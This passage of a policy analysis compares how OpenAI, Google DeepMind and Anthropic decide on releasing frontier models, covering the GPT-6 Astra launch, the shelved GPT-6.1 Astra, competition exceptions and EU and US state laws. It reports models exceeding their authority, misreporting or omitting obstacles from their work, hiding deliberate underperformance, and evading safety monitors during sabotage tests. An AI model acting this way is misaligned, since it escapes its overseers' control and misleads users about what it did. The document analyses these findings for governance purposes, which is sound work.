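OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat release as a separate decision because it exposes a model to outsiders, and they base that decision on evidence about the safeguards that outside users will face. Anthropic did the same until February 2026, but now makes a broader judgement about whether the benefits of its models justify their risks.

### What a developer has to show

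Before a release, OpenAI's staff prepare a Capabilities Report with the results of their tests. If the model has reached a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report. It sets out each way the planned release could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against it, how well they work, how much risk remains and where the evidence is weak. For each safeguard, staff choose a measure and a target score.

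The Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and suggest stronger ones or a more limited release. The individual safeguards have numerical targets, but OpenAI gives no figure for how much risk may remain overall.

OpenAI lists three arguments that could show a release is safe from malicious users: that the model refuses dangerous requests even when people try to trick it, that monitoring catches offenders before they do too much damage, and that the company gives access only to people it has good reason to trust. A developer can partly substitute one argument for another, for example by relaxing refusals for a small group of vetted security researchers.

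When OpenAI adopted this test in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing "high risk" models, having previously ruled out anything above "medium". The change was smaller than it appears from the labels, because the 2023 limit applied to a model's score after safeguards, whereas the 2025 labels describe what a model can do without them. A model that had dangerous knowledge but reliably refused to share it might have scored medium under the old rule and High under the new one, and OpenAI could have released it under either. But the company did replace a fixed limit with a judgement about whether its safeguards were good enough.

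Google DeepMind asks whether safeguards have reduced the added likelihood of harm from a particular release to an acceptable level. It considers how well the safeguards withstand attack, how many people will get access, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and what other public models can already do. The company can skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as a trial with a few trusted testers, if its governance body would accept the remaining risk even from a model that had reached a threshold. This is sensible because a trial that would be safe even with a dangerous model does not need to wait for the full assessment.

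Anthropic now weighs benefits against risks in its Risk Reports instead of applying its former Deployment Standard. It plans to keep its ASL-3 protections, or better ones, against known chemical and biological weapons. These protections include filters at least as robust as its original Constitutional Classifiers (AI systems that screen conversations for dangerous content), exemptions for trusted users, and rewards for outsiders who find ways round the filters. Anthropic expects them to be good enough but does not guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

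These tests can lead to different decisions about the same evidence. Suppose two models are equally likely to help a terrorist, but one is much more useful for medical research. Anthropic could more easily justify releasing the more useful one. Under OpenAI's written test, usefulness should make no difference, because the advisory group considers only the model's abilities, the threats, the safeguards and the risk already present from other developers' models. Google DeepMind is in between, since it wants proportionate safeguards that balance safety with innovation. States that shared a licence would have to agree on whether benefits count, or one regulator could approve a model that another refused.

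### Who signs, and what outsiders see

OpenAI's leadership can reject the advisory group's recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. Any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, though OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive information. At a major release, the company publishes its test results and its reasons for releasing the model. If the model is above the High threshold, the company also describes the safeguards. It uses outside testers if it thinks a release warrants them and suitable testers are available.

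Google DeepMind does not name the body that approves a release, so it is hard to tell how independent that body is from the people who want to launch the product. The company aims to inform governments if a model at a Critical Capability Level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but this leaves out much that a regulator might want to know. On September 18, 2026, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed that its Gemini AI had broken into three companies during a cybersecurity test in May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The aim may not have covered that incident, because it applies only to models at a Critical Capability Level.

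Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to release a model. The company publishes its analysis at release, so the public can judge the reasoning only when it is too late to influence the decision. For models at its automated research threshold, Anthropic also plans to have at least one disinterested outside expert review its Risk Reports. It announced in November that it had met that threshold, so the plan should now apply.

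### From precaution to routine

The table shows how the companies handled important releases from May 2025 to November 2026.

| Model | Date | Reason for caution | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed ASL-3 safeguards | Released it with ASL-3 protections |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | OpenAI treated it as High in biology | Released it with safeguards for that level |
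| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | OpenAI treated it as High in cyberattack | Released it with cyber safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Strong ability to find software flaws | Gave it to selected organisations first |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July 2026 | OpenAI treated all three as High in cyberattack and biology | Released them with safeguards adapted to each model |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Critical in cyberattack | Released it broadly, but kept advanced cyber work to a small group |
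| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October 2026 | Exceeded its authority and misreported its actions in tests | Shelved the release |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 2026 | Both Critical in cyberattack; Astra also High in AI self-improvement | Released them, with the most permissive cyber settings for a separately approved group |
| Anthropic's new frontier models | November 2026 | Safety and security work needed time to keep up | Paused general release |

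In 2025, precautionary findings changed the terms on which Anthropic and OpenAI released models but did not prevent the releases. Both companies had already built suitable safeguards, so they could treat a model as dangerous without delaying its release for long. This is probably the best way for a threshold to work, and it gives developers a reason to prepare early. OpenAI starts work on safeguards as soon as a model seems likely to reach a threshold, before any formal finding.

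The High label for cyberattack soon became routine. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in this area. The company then extended its safeguards to GPT-5.4 Thinking, which AI Productivity describes as OpenAI's first general-purpose model with such protections. By July, all three models in the GPT-5.6 family were at High, according to their system card. Staff could still use the label to see which safeguards a model needed, but it no longer distinguished an unusually dangerous model from an ordinary new one.

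The release of Claude Mythos Preview did not depend on a comparable label, because Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattack. A regulator relying only on the company's written thresholds would have had no cyber limit to enforce.

### What OpenAI showed for Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability and two days after confirming that the model had it. The evidence of danger was strong. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks from known flaws. Because the model might have learned about those flaws in training, OpenAI made another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unreported flaws. When experts tested Astra against a hardened browser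 and operating system, it found new flaws in both and combined them into complete attacks, one of which ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards could prevent outsiders from using these abilities. In tests where people or programs tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for Sol, so the failure rate fell from 41% to 8.5%.

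An 8.5% failure rate is still too high for refusals to be the only safeguard. If an attacker made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough illustration. OpenAI also uses separate classifiers to detect cyber abuse, looks for patterns across several conversations, and makes the model refuse more requests from accounts it considers risky.

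Another set of safeguards addresses Astra's own behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the company's monitors flagged serious misaligned behaviour about half as often for Astra as for Sol. OpenAI also monitors all outside use of Astra that involves tools. If the monitor stops a task, a user of ChatGPT or Codex (OpenAI's coding product) may be able to review the action and continue, but for customers who connect to the model through their own software, the task ends.

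The same overview warns about those monitors, because Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol can. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose, it could do so undetected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI points out that testers had instructed the model to hide what it was doing, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. This is a fair defence of the release, but it means OpenAI was relying more on the model's good behaviour and less on its own ability to catch bad behaviour.

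The results of outside testing were less favourable. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised in August to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate Astra's cyber abilities before deployment. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Astra was more likely than Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks on a simulated software supply chain. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported this result after the launch and noted that the institute had not attacked any real systems.

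OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it respected security restrictions in the company's tests. Both findings can be correct, because a model may behave well in one kind of task and badly in another, and the testers may have used different safeguards. But a regulator deciding on the release would have needed both sets of results, with enough detail to understand why they differed.

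### One model on several sets of terms

Astra's launch involved several decisions about who could use which abilities. The table combines OpenAI's account with Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

| Who | What they could do with Astra |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | General work and defensive tasks such as secure code review; OpenAI blocked the creation of attacks |
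| Users whose accounts OpenAI considered risky | The same, with a wider range of cyber requests refused |
| A small group of testers | Advanced cybersecurity work from the start |
| Approved members of Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders | Advanced work for defensive purposes, at a later date |

The underlying model is the same in every row, but the risk differs. OpenAI's published results for Astra's cyber abilities describe the model with Daybreak Blue access, so they would overstate what an ordinary user could do. A licence for "Astra" alone would therefore be too vague. It would have to specify the safeguards, functions and group of users, and the developer would need further permission for any change to these that added significant risk.

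OpenAI already has such a rule. Its framework calls for a new assessment if a significant change to the terms of an existing release makes the earlier reports out of date. Letting customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) is one example, and publishing the weights would be another. Publication needs special care because a company can close an account or tighten a filter, but cannot recall weights that others have copied. Google DeepMind also allows for publication if it decides that the benefits outweigh the risks.

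Separate terms also help because the same abilities are useful for attack and defence. Withholding Astra's cyber functions from everyone would have denied defenders a good way of finding flaws, while giving them to everyone would have helped attackers as well. The limited release gives a head start only to defenders on OpenAI's list. OpenAI admitted that its safeguards would at first cause more inconvenience than it wanted, and could interrupt legitimate work that had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

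This arrangement depends on how well the company vets users. An approved user may be dishonest or have their account stolen, and a larger group is harder to check. OpenAI seems to have become more careful. For GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it planned to offer reduced cyber refusals at launch only to a smaller group that it had separately approved for its Daybreak Red programme, according to the system card quoted by thezvi.

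Governments can also change the terms of release. In mid-2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two latest frontier models, citing national security concerns that it did not define, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The order did not restrict other users. Under an international licence, states would need to decide whether one government could impose such a limit alone, since it would affect users in all the other states.

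### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026, where it would handle longer and more complicated tasks with less human help. On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the release. In OpenAI's tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, or inaccurately reported what it had done. It also behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

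Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and communicating with users. It had improved in other ways, including being less prone to what the company calls model laziness, a tendency to give up when a task gets hard. According to Mint, OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and preventing it from acting without permission.

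These qualities could conflict. Suppose a user asks a model to repair a program, and the repair requires a password the model does not have. A lazy model stops too soon, but a persistent one may look for the password in another folder, finish the repair and leave the search out of its report. Training that rewards only the finished repair may make the model both more useful and less trustworthy.

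A regulator could not have found these faults before training began, because they lay in how the trained model behaved on long tasks. The regulator might have approved the training plan, the security of the weights and the sandbox, and all three might have been adequate. Tests on checkpoints might have given some warning, but the release decision would still need tests of the final version. The case is good evidence against a single approval that covers both training and release.

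Capability thresholds would not have revealed the problem either. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra at Critical earlier that month, so a model could reach the company's highest level and still be released. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 because of how the model used its abilities. The company's framework allows such a decision, since a Safeguards Report can rely on the claim that a model follows instructions, and these tests would have weakened that claim.

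OpenAI was willing to shelve a model after paying to train it, which partly answers the worry that developers will always release a model once they have paid for its training. But GPT-6 Astra was already on the market, so the company still had a strong product to sell. A smaller developer with only one new model might find it much harder to wait.

Withholding a model from release does not remove the risks of theft and internal use. Jain said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, which suggests that the bar for internal use may be lower. A regulator that refuses a release should therefore also ask what the developer intends to do with the model.

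### What OpenAI released seven weeks later

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on November 17, 50 days after the news about GPT-6.1. The card, as quoted by thezvi, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. This resembles one of the faults Jain described in GPT-6.1, though it may have been less severe.

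OpenAI may have had good reasons to accept the problem in the new models. It had added more monitoring and, after finding that the models had become easier to trick, had corrected that separate weakness by adjusting their refusals. But without a published standard for honest reporting, outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 met the bar that GPT-6.1 had missed or whether OpenAI had judged it more leniently. A regulator could reduce this doubt by agreeing on a test before seeing the results. The test could, for example, measure how often a model exceeds its instructions or misreports its work in a fixed set of long tasks.

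Even an agreed test might not settle the matter. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's high-level biological tests, but Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. Another evaluator, SecureBio, found both gains and losses. thezvi suspects that the model recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed. This is speculation, but it is harder to dismiss because OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could hide deliberate underperformance. OpenAI did not classify the new models as Critical in biology, but it has begun to prepare for a model that reaches that level.

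### Anthropic's pause on general release

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he called it costly to delay launching models, both internally and commercially. The company had still released updates to its Mythos and Fable models in recent months.

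Unlike OpenAI's decision, Anthropic's pause covers a group of future models and does not depend on a fault in one of them. Such a pause can give staff time to improve safeguards that every new model will use. It is also harder to assess, because there is no failed test that a new version could pass. Anthropic's current framework sets no condition that would have required the pause or that would end it.

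A pause on general release does not by itself stop a company from offering a model to selected partners or using it internally. If Anthropic keeps improving its internal models, the gap between what its staff and the public can use will grow. The pause would then reduce the risk of misuse by outsiders but do little about sabotage from within the company.

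## Exceptions for competition and the power to change the rules

A company can set aside its own conditions for training or release without breaking its framework, either by using an exception already in the text or by changing the text. The written exceptions concern competitors and are based on the idea that a safeguard protects the world less when other developers don't use it.

### OpenAI's permission to lower its safeguards

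OpenAI's 2025 framework covers the case where another company develops or releases a model at the High or Critical threshold without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, it may lower its own requirements for that type of danger, within three limits:

- It must assess that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must acknowledge the change publicly.
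- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

The last limit could still allow weak safeguards, because it only requires OpenAI's to be stronger than the competitor's. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, with OpenAI at 90 and a competitor at 40. OpenAI could drop to 41, and if the competitor then fell to 20, OpenAI could drop to 21. Only the limit on overall risk would prevent these reductions, and OpenAI assesses that risk itself. The company does not appear to have used the exception so far.

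### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's commitments, by contrast, start lower and become stricter in three scenarios. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those past the company's threshold for automated research.

| Scenario | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
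| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for safety | Delay development and deployment until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

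The table omits the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and one of them has weak safeguards. Neither commitment to delay applies in that case. Anthropic also expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. Williams and Freund explain that the old policy required strong safeguards by default but let Anthropic lower them if competitors did not match them. Anthropic therefore had to keep its safeguards when it lacked evidence about competitors, but under the new policy it is free to continue without that evidence.

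This has mattered more since Anthropic announced in November that it had met the research threshold. The first scenario is hard to establish while the leading companies are only a few months apart, and the second would require good evidence about every close competitor.

Google DeepMind gives a milder warning that some of its measures must be widely adopted to deliver their full benefit. This is a good argument for common rules, but it does not by itself release the company from its conditions.

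### When one developer's pause lowers the total risk

Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment because of what it calls a collective action problem, in which the danger depends on what all developers do and no single company can control it. Anthropic argues that if one developer stops to build safeguards while others carry on without them, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

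Whether a pause backfires in this way depends on how competitors respond. Suppose developers A and B are building similar models, and each has a 4 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe if it continues without better safeguards. A developer that pauses to install them reduces its own risk to 1 in 1,000. These figures are invented, and they are small enough that adding the two developers' risks gives an accurate enough total.

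| What happens | Risk from A | Risk from B | Total, in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither pauses | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| A pauses, B carries on as before | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| A pauses, B speeds up and tests less | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Both pause | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Pausing lowers A's risk by 3, so it lowers the total risk as long as B's risk rises by less than 3. B's risk might rise because B rushes, or because B wins customers whom A would have served more safely. B's risk might also fall if A uses the time for safety research that B can copy.

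A short pause by a developer with a long lead gives B little chance to exploit it, which is roughly Anthropic's first scenario. A pause of several years with B close behind is much more likely to backfire. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's new policy, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the old policy was heading towards such a pause. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well need protection from state-backed attackers within two years, and he saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without stopping or drastically slowing development.

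When OpenAI slowed its training in August 2026, neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind appears to have weakened its safeguards to take advantage, and Anthropic paused some of its riskier training at around the same time. This is some evidence about short pauses, but only weak evidence about how a competitor would respond to a pause of a year or more, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both dealing with incidents of their own.

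### What changes when a rule binds both

Developers also care about money. Suppose A and B each earn 10 points if both continue and 8 if both pause. If only one pauses, it earns 4 and the other earns 14. Each company also subtracts 1 point for every 1-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe. If neither company becomes more reckless when the other pauses, the results are as follows, with A's score first.

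| | B continues | B pauses |
|---|---|---|
| **A continues** | 2, 2 | 9, −1 |
| **A pauses** | −1, 9 | 6, 6 |

When both continue, for example, each earns 10 and bears a cost of 8, which leaves 2. A does better by continuing whether B continues (2 rather than −1) or pauses (9 rather than 6), and the same is true for B. So both continue and score 2, although both would prefer to pause together and score 6. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A rule that made both pause would leave each company better off and cut the total risk from 8 to 2.

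A company that secretly continues while the other pauses gains 3 points, so to deter cheating, the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty must be more than 3. If inspectors catch half of all violations, a penalty above 6 is enough, but if they catch one in ten, it has to be above 30. Inspectors also have to catch violations early enough to prevent a catastrophe, because a fine can't undo one.

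Karnofsky does not think the prisoner's dilemma describes today's industry. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat another's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. In a prisoner's dilemma, a competitor also gains from the other's pause, but it would still prefer a joint pause to a race. If B subtracts *w* points for each chance in 1,000, it prefers a joint pause only when 8 − 2*w* is greater than 10 − 8*w*, or when *w* is above one third. A company that gives the risk less weight than that would reject a voluntary agreement, and a government would have to compel it to pause.

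Developers outside the rule can undo some of its benefit. Suppose a third developer, C, adds a risk of 2 and has not joined. The rule takes 6 off the combined risk from A and B, so the total falls unless C's risk rises by 6 or more. If A paused alone, that margin would be 3, and each further member of similar size would add another 3. A rule could therefore probably still reduce total risk with a few weak developers outside it, but one strong outsider with plenty of computing power might be enough to cancel the reduction.

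Models with published weights are particularly hard to regulate because anyone with suitable hardware can train them further. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI wants discussions of international standards to cover these models and expects a global standard to help with collective action problems.

### The dispute over Anthropic's revision

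Many people had thought Anthropic's old commitment to pause was binding, and some complained in February 2026 that the company had made it look firmer than it was. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave that impression and did not correct it, but they point out that every version of the policy had an exception. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling recklessly towards an imminent global catastrophe. The second version's exception was much broader, and let the company lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would also press the US government to regulate.

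The defenders are right about the text, but the critics have a fair complaint about how Anthropic presented it. The commitment was prominent and the exception was in a footnote, so a reader could easily have relied on the commitment without knowing it had an exception.

Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression. He had argued for the change for about a year, and denies that a voluntary pause was ever a main purpose of these frameworks. He wanted them to push companies to build safeguards, to try out practices that laws could later adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. He says the old policy was good at pushing Anthropic to build safeguards when the goal was ambitious but achievable, as with filters against biological misuse, but worked badly when the goal was out of reach. He also worries that the focus on protecting model weights led Anthropic to neglect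 more ordinary security work.

His most important argument is that the old policy made honest assessment harder. A finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause, at great cost and with little visible public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models were less capable, or the safeguards closer to ready, than they might be. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but when a company decides whether it has to stop, the cost of stopping can distort its judgement. Anthropic responded by removing the requirement to pause. A regulator could instead keep that requirement and have someone other than the developer decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

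Karnofsky also doubted that any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly because of such a policy. Less than six months later, OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra, mainly because of a written threshold. That pause was partial and fairly short, so he may still be right about long pauses, but the threshold had more effect than he expected.

Williams and Freund were rather negative about the revision at first but became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options if it could not build the required safeguards: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last because the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They still think Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that a report in which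 it admits to high risk will attract less attention than a pause would have.

They also argue that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a set capability level. This criticism is hard to answer, because the collective-action argument justifies dropping only those promises that would put a company far behind. They also feared that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their rules, but this has not clearly happened. Google DeepMind made its condition for further training firmer in April, and OpenAI has added requirements for training since August.

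### Approval when others' risks are the excuse

Anthropic's new policy still leaves a temptation to understate a model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds. A Risk Report can justify going ahead partly on the grounds that other developers' models unavoidably pose similar dangers. If Anthropic makes this argument while judging the industry's overall risk to be high, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role, both the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

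The policy does not specify who decides whether the role is "major". The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about how to interpret the policy. If the role did not count as major, only the officer and the chief executive would approve the report.

Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total risk. This is valuable because every company can use marginal-risk reasoning to excuse itself at the same time. If five companies offer models that would help a terrorist equally well, withdrawing any one of them changes nothing, because the terrorist can use another. Each company can then truthfully claim that its model adds no risk, although the five together create the danger.

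The reasoning is much weaker for harm that a model causes by its own actions. If a model sabotages its developer's security systems, badly contained models elsewhere do not reduce the damage. A comparison with competitors may therefore sometimes justify weaker filters on a released model, but it is a poor reason to relax containment during training. OpenAI's exception does not make this distinction, and its wording is broad enough to cover the safeguards that Critical models need during development.

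### Who can change the text

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the Board approves them in consultation with the Trust. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice. Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for a decision that depends heavily on marginal risk, but the Board could abolish that requirement by consulting the Trust, without needing its approval.

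At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without the group's advice, though the Board can reverse a decision. OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year. None of the three companies needs an outside body's approval to change its framework.

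Companies have sometimes changed a rule soon after it became difficult to follow. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and its new policy extended the deadline to six months. On February 10, 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but added that the threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out. Fourteen days later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced that threshold with a higher one and dropped the requirement that Anthropic make an affirmative case on reaching the old one.

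Anthropic may have had reasons other than evasion for the change. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model anyway, and Karnofsky had wanted the revision long before. Anthropic also argued that it was better to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels. Still, a licence would not constrain a developer much if the developer could raise a threshold two weeks after struggling to show that its model was below it.

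OpenAI's timing was similar, but it intended its rewrite to extend its safeguards. It announced the rewrite eleven days after it could no longer rule out that Astra was at Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was revising the document because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, and that most of the text dated from 2023.

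### Whether training conditions go first

Companies might abandon conditions on training sooner than conditions on release, because stopping a training run is expensive and outsiders are less likely to notice when a company drops the requirement to do so. Revisions to safety frameworks up to February 2026 give this idea some support. In February 2025 Google DeepMind made a hold on development an optional part of its response. Two months later OpenAI raised or removed most of its Critical thresholds, the only ones at which it must halt development. In May Anthropic narrowed the security standard that controlled its training and left its standard for release unchanged.

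But conditions for release became weaker too, sometimes in the same revision. OpenAI's 2025 framework also replaced a fixed limit on release with a judgement about safeguards, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause for both development and release.

A better predictor of whether a commitment survives revision is whether the company had already built the safeguard. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections, which were in place and affordable, but turned its commitment to security it had not yet achieved into a recommendation for the industry. Training conditions are more likely to be weakened in this way because they tend to apply to the most dangerous future models, whose safeguards often do not exist yet.

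Since April 2026 the trend has mostly reversed, with Google DeepMind and OpenAI both setting firmer conditions on training. OpenAI also plans a framework that combines its training and deployment safeguards. Both OpenAI and Anthropic held back training when their written rules did not clearly require it. The claim that developers drop training conditions first therefore describes 2025 fairly well, but not 2026.

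The new conditions may not last, however. A company that pauses once is not obliged to pause again. OpenAI has set out its requirements for training runs and its reviews between stages only in guidelines and posts. Its Safety Advisory Group must review changes to the framework, but until OpenAI adds these conditions to the framework, it can probably drop them without that review.

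## What lawmakers and the companies' own proposals have taken from the frameworks

A law can impose consequences on a company that drops its own safety rules. The European Union and three American states have built on the frameworks, mostly by requiring developers to write, publish and follow safety rules. The developer still decides whether its model is safe enough. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's leaders each proposed going further.

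### The EU's condition for proceeding

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). Developers can show they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it.

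The Code's safety and security chapter has much the same structure as the companies' frameworks. For each systemic risk, a signatory normally defines tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It then judges whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin like the 6x buffer in Anthropic's first policy.

The chapter's fourth commitment allows a signatory to proceed with developing the model, placing it on the market or using it only if the signatory has judged the risk acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the signatory must first take measures such as adding safeguards or restricting the model, and then assess the risk again. The Code's condition is the broadest in the four texts because it covers training, release and, on a natural reading, the developer's own use.

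However, the signatory sets the criteria and makes the decision itself. It must give the European AI Office a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market, but it does not need the office's approval. The full report can arrive up to 15 business days after release if the signatory sends an interim report and the office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers and order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but these powers are best suited to models already on the market.

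The Code's legal force during training is less certain. The Act's duty to reduce systemic risk mentions risks from development, but the Act excludes from its scope research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A company that trained a model in the United States and never offered it in Europe could argue that its promise about development was voluntary.

### Three American state laws

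California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they set and test capability thresholds, protect unreleased weights, and review their safeguards before releasing a model or using one extensively inside the company. The framework must also explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight.

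The developer must publish a report by the time it releases a new model and regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of internal use. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

SB 53 legally requires a large developer to comply with the safety framework it publishes. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million revenue threshold and a much smaller share for the leading developers. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would therefore penalise a company that ignored its own safety threshold, but not one that openly raised the threshold first.

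Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for SB 53, which thezvi takes as evidence that a company will, if necessary, give the government one document and use another "for real". There may be good reasons to keep the two separate, since a company can be more ambitious in a document that doesn't expose it to fines. But the state can then enforce only the less ambitious one, and the public has to work out which one applies to a given decision.

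New York's RAISE Act originally went further. The version the legislature passed in 2025 prohibited a large developer from releasing a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would not have needed permission to release a model, but a court could have decided afterwards that it should not have done so. The amended law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, drops this prohibition and closely follows California's approach. It differs mainly in giving developers 72 hours to report an incident and in creating an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them.

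Illinois passed SB 315 in early 2026 with Anthropic's support. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups it with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation, which requires developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents. He contrasts such laws with "more serious and binding regulation", under which a government could block a release.

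| Instrument | Training | Internal deployment | Release | Document or permission? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Only if the company judges the risk acceptable | Same condition, on a natural reading | Same condition, with a report to the AI Office | Document; the company decides, but the Commission can act later |
| California, SB 53 | No condition; the framework must cover security of unreleased weights | The framework must cover review before extensive use; regular summaries go to the state | Public report by the time of release | Document |
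| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | Document |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No approval needed | No approval needed | No approval needed; developers disclose procedures and tests | Document |

Lawmakers have adopted the parts of the frameworks that describe thresholds, tests and safeguards, but have left the final decision with the company. None of the four instruments requires a developer to wait for official approval.

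### Amodei's five principles

Earlier in 2026, Amodei had proposed a stronger role for government, modelled on aviation regulation. Qualified third parties would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers could still train a model and use it internally without passing such a test.

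His essay of November 30 extends the idea to those earlier stages. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives a detailed summary of the five principles, which would apply only to frontier companies:

- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, as well as at release. It would also report serious incidents.
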